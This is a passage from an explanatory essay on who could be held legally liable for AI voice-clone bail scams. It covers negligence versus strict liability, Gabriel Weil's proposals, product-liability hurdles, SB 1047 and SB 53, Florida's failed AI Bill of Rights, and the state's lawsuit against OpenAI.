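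It isn't clear what Shooster meant by "accountable". A company is liable for negligence if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it has to pay for harm it causes whether or not it took care. Shooster's literal wording amounts to strict liability, since his only condition was misuse. But his call for authentication suggests he meant negligence, because authentication is a precaution that a careful company would take. He may also have meant fines from a regulator.

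The National Consumers League (2025), an American consumer group, later made similar demands. It called on companies to build AI systems that resist fraudulent use and on policymakers to hold those companies accountable for failures.

### Why make the company pay?

Shooster did not explain why an AI company should pay for what a scammer does. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made a much fuller argument for AI liability that can supply the missing reasoning, although there is no evidence that Shooster had read it.

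Weil starts with an economic argument in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview. He describes training and deploying advanced AI as risky, including for some people who have no dealings with the developer. A company that keeps the revenue without paying for the harm will take too many risks. If it has to pay, it has a reason to keep spending on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. The company is also well placed to choose the precautions because it knows its own system better than a legislator does.

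Weil prefers strict liability for advanced AI because in a negligence suit, the victim usually has to identify what a reasonable company would have done differently. With a new technology, there may be no known precaution that would have worked. A developer could follow every industry custom, release something dangerous, and owe nothing.

Weil also wants larger punitive damages, because no company could pay for a catastrophe after the fact. Suppose an AI system causes a $1 million loss in a way that had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that risk is $100 million, and Weil would let a court add damages on roughly that scale. The developer would then pay for the risk it took even though the disaster never happened. This proposal would not help scam victims, because a bail scam has no realistic chance of turning into a catastrophe.

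Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, has argued that norms for AI are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) is a reply to Frazier. Strict liability avoids part of the problem he raises, because the court does not have to decide what a careful developer would have done.

A harder objection is that lawsuits deter poorly when most victims never sue. If victims recover only one dollar in fifty of what they lose, a company that causes $5 million in losses pays $100,000 and has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Courts could fix the incentive by multiplying damages by fifty in the cases that succeed, but the US Supreme Court has said few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages will be constitutional.

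Liability can also deter useful things. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) argues that special penalties for AI would discourage people from using it and favor large firms over start-ups and nonprofits. The National Consumers League also wants tougher sentences for fraud that involves AI. Lyons's argument is a good one against that proposal, because a victim loses just as much to a clone as to a human mimic. It is weaker against authentication, because only the company that runs a cloning tool can check who is using it.

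### Is misuse the user's fault?

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, thinks lawmakers should concentrate on the user. Its *Artificial Intelligence* supports prohibiting certain applications and "punishing bad actors", but not regulating how companies develop the technology. A scammer who clones a voice has done something worse than the company that sold him the tool.

But two parties can be responsible for the same harm. Some courts have made landlords pay for crimes that working locks would have prevented, although the intruder was plainly the main culprit. Courts usually ask whether the defendant should have foreseen the crime and could reasonably have prevented it. Voice-clone scams were easy to foresee by September 2024, since Florida's attorney general had warned residents about them the year before.

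Prevention depends more on the kind of company. A service that runs a cloning model on its own servers can check each customer. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) notes that once an AI model is released, its developer has limited control over how others modify and use it, particularly if the model is open source. Shooster's phrase "if their products are misused" covers both cases, but the argument for liability is much stronger when the company runs the model itself.

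### Who could Shooster's father have sued?

Frank Shooster would find it hard to win a lawsuit over the call he received, even if the voice was a clone, which is likely but unproven. In a negligence claim, he would have to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused him harm of a kind the law compensates. Under strict liability, he would not have to prove carelessness, but he would still have to prove causation and harm, which present most of his difficulties.

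The scammer would be the easiest defendant to hold liable in law because he lied on purpose, so nobody would have to argue about negligence or strict liability. A fraud claim normally requires a loss, which Frank did not have, but he could try to sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In practice, the scammer would be the hardest defendant to sue because someone would first have to find "Mike Rivers".

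A voice-cloning service would be easier to find than the scammers, if anyone knew which one they used. The service can sometimes be identified from a recording. After a robocall imitated Joe Biden before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, the voice-security company Pindrop compared the audio with samples from more than 120 known voice-synthesis tools. Szabo (2024), in *Testimony of Carl Szabo*, cited the case to Congress as evidence that existing laws can deal with misuse. There is no sign, however, that Frank had a recording to analyze.

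Under market share liability, victims who cannot identify the manufacturer of a harmful product can recover from each company that sold it, in proportion to its share of sales. Courts developed the doctrine for people harmed by a drug that many companies had made to the same formula, and Lior (2024) considers applying it to AI in *Holding AI Accountable*. It fits voice cloning badly because cloning tools differ in how well they check for consent, so a careful company would pay for the carelessness of others. An open-source tool may also have no sales to count.

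But if a recording existed and pointed to a company that had only asked the user to check a box, as four of the six in Consumer Reports' test did, Frank could argue that the company had been careless. The evidence that such scams are foreseeable has grown since then. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED to ask how they keep scammers off their tools. Letters from 2026 cannot show what a company knew in 2024, but they will make it harder for these four to claim in future cases that they could not have foreseen the scams.

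The company would answer that the scammers' crime, not its own conduct, caused any harm to Frank. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, but not always when the missing precaution was meant to prevent that very crime. A consent check is meant to stop impersonation, so Frank would have a decent reply. He would have more trouble showing that a check would have made any difference, because the scammers could have used an open-source tool or an actor instead.

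Under strict product liability, Frank would have to prove that the company's tool was a defective product, but not that the company was careless. Companies dispute that such tools are products. In a chatbot case covered in Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable for product liability.

A defect would also be hard to prove because the tool worked. Frank would have to argue that a cloning tool without a real consent check has a defective design. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that since 1998, influential guidance for judges has called for weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Florida's Supreme Court declined to follow that guidance in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept a test based on how safe an ordinary consumer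 would expect the product to be. That test is hard to apply when the consumer is a scammer and the product did what he wanted.

The company that runs the service may also have developed the underlying model. If it didn't, liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology, as the law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. The deployer may then have a claim against the developer. If the scammers ran an open-source model themselves, they were the deployer, and Frank would have to argue that the developer was careless to release the model at all. Weil's strict liability proposal probably would not cover that developer either, because it concerns advanced systems with catastrophic risks.

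If Frank sued any of these companies, he would still have the problem that he lost no money. His injury was the fright, and Florida courts generally do not award damages for distress caused by negligence without a physical impact or physical symptoms. Gary Schildhorn, the Philadelphia lawyer who nearly paid in a similar scam, told the Senate in 2023 that victims like him had no remedy.

A victim who lost money would have only a somewhat stronger claim. Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, gave a courier $15,000 in July 2025 after a call in what sounded like her daughter's voice, according to AI Standard of Care. She would still have to identify the tool used and hold its developer liable even though a criminal's act came between the developer and her loss. Courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence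 with some qualifications as a way to govern AI developers, would widen the duty of care for economic and emotional injuries when a model acts like a human wrongdoer. A voice clone that reads out a scammer's script may not meet that condition.

### Would a new rule work better?

Congress could set a fixed penalty that applies even when there is no loss. Miami New Times described a bill from Representative María Elvira Salazar that would give people a property right in their own voices and fine those who sell services for cloning them without permission $50,000. The bill would protect Jay, whose voice the scammers copied, rather than Frank, who heard it. Enforcing it would still require someone to identify the service the scammers used.

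The AI Fraud Accountability Act would do less about the companies. Congressman Vern Buchanan's office presented it as a crackdown on people who use AI impersonations to defraud others, and the people who called Frank were already breaking the law.

Authentication would be more likely to help, because a regulator could enforce it before anyone got a call. Consumer groups are already pressing for something similar under laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. The Consumer Federation of America's *Speechify's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2026) accuses Speechify of having virtually no safeguards and describes cloning a voice from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds without having to read the verification script. This approach is close to Shooster's earlier work against food companies and does not depend on finding the victim of a particular call, but it would not stop a scammer with an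 open-source tool.

### SB 1047 was about much larger harms

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, the day after the call to Frank. The bill would not have covered the scam, so although Shooster was asking for AI regulation that same week, he did not necessarily want this bill.

The final text applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million in computing to train, and to some costly modifications of them. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent it, and it could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every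 year and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from certain crimes that an AI system committed with little human oversight. The definition also covered other, similarly grave threats to public safety. Under the bill, the attorney general could sue for violations, but victims could not. The labor commissioner could enforce the whistleblower protections.

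More than 16,000 frauds of $30,000 each would be needed to reach the bill's $500 million threshold. Even that many would probably not count, because ordinary fraud by human criminals is not on the list. The FBI reported just over $5 million in losses to AI distress scams in 2025, about 1 percent of the threshold. A voice-cloning model would also almost certainly have cost too little to train for the bill to cover it.

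That last gap is close to the reason Newsom gave for the veto. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on the system's actual risks. He worried that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous as the largest ones, and that a law covering only the largest would give the public a false sense of security. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a statement from his office that the veto left everyone less safe.

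Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed the bill, made the contrast with scams more directly. She said it favored "hypothetical existential risks" over demonstrable ones such as misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes (quoted in CalChamber 2024). That is a fair description of the bill's priorities but a weak reason to reject it, since a legislature can pass one law on catastrophes and another on fraud.

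The two laws would need different arguments. The case for a scam law is that losses have already happened and the precaution is fairly cheap, while the case for SB 1047 was that an unprecedented disaster was likely enough to justify costly safeguards. Liability proposals from the AI safety community often focus on unprecedented disasters too. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability* cites one from the Legal Priorities Project, which asked the Senate to make developers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from high-risk weapons. Shooster's statement about misuse does not show whether he supported or opposed such a proposal.

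### New laws and a lawsuit

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and sets rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, but it dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Like SB 1047, it does not address bail scams.

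Florida came closer to what Shooster had asked for when its Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pushed for an "AI Bill of Rights". The bill would have restricted minors' use of AI, required more transparency and created ways to hold the industry liable, according to Central Florida Public Media's *FSU shooting raises questions over AI use in violent crime* (2026). The state Senate passed it overwhelmingly, but the House, where Shooster had sought a seat, never took it up in the regular session. Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026) reported that this was largely because Speaker Daniel Perez sided with President Trump's call for a single federal framework. DeSantis tried again in a special session, and Perez blocked the bill. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Courage* (2026) praised Perez for blocking it and called the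 bill "troublingly broad and vague".

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, instead sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, arguing that ChatGPT is unsafe for its users and the public. He had already opened an investigation into whether the chatbot played a role in a shooting at Florida State University, as Central Florida Public Media reported. Mak (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment*, called the suit a novel use of product liability law for AI. The complaint also accuses the company of deceptive trade practices and failure to warn, according to an article on the website CCStartup. According to the same article, OpenAI cannot blame someone else for ChatGPT's text, as social media companies often do with their users' posts, because the chatbot generates the text itself. A voice-cloning company could more plausibly blame the scammer,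 who chooses the words.

The deceptive-practices claim resembles the false-advertising cases that Shooster used to bring. The public-safety claim, like his remark about misuse, raises the question of how far a company must answer for what its users do. A ruling against OpenAI on that point could help someone in Frank's position hold a company liable for a criminal's use of its tool, but it would not help him identify the tool or show a loss.
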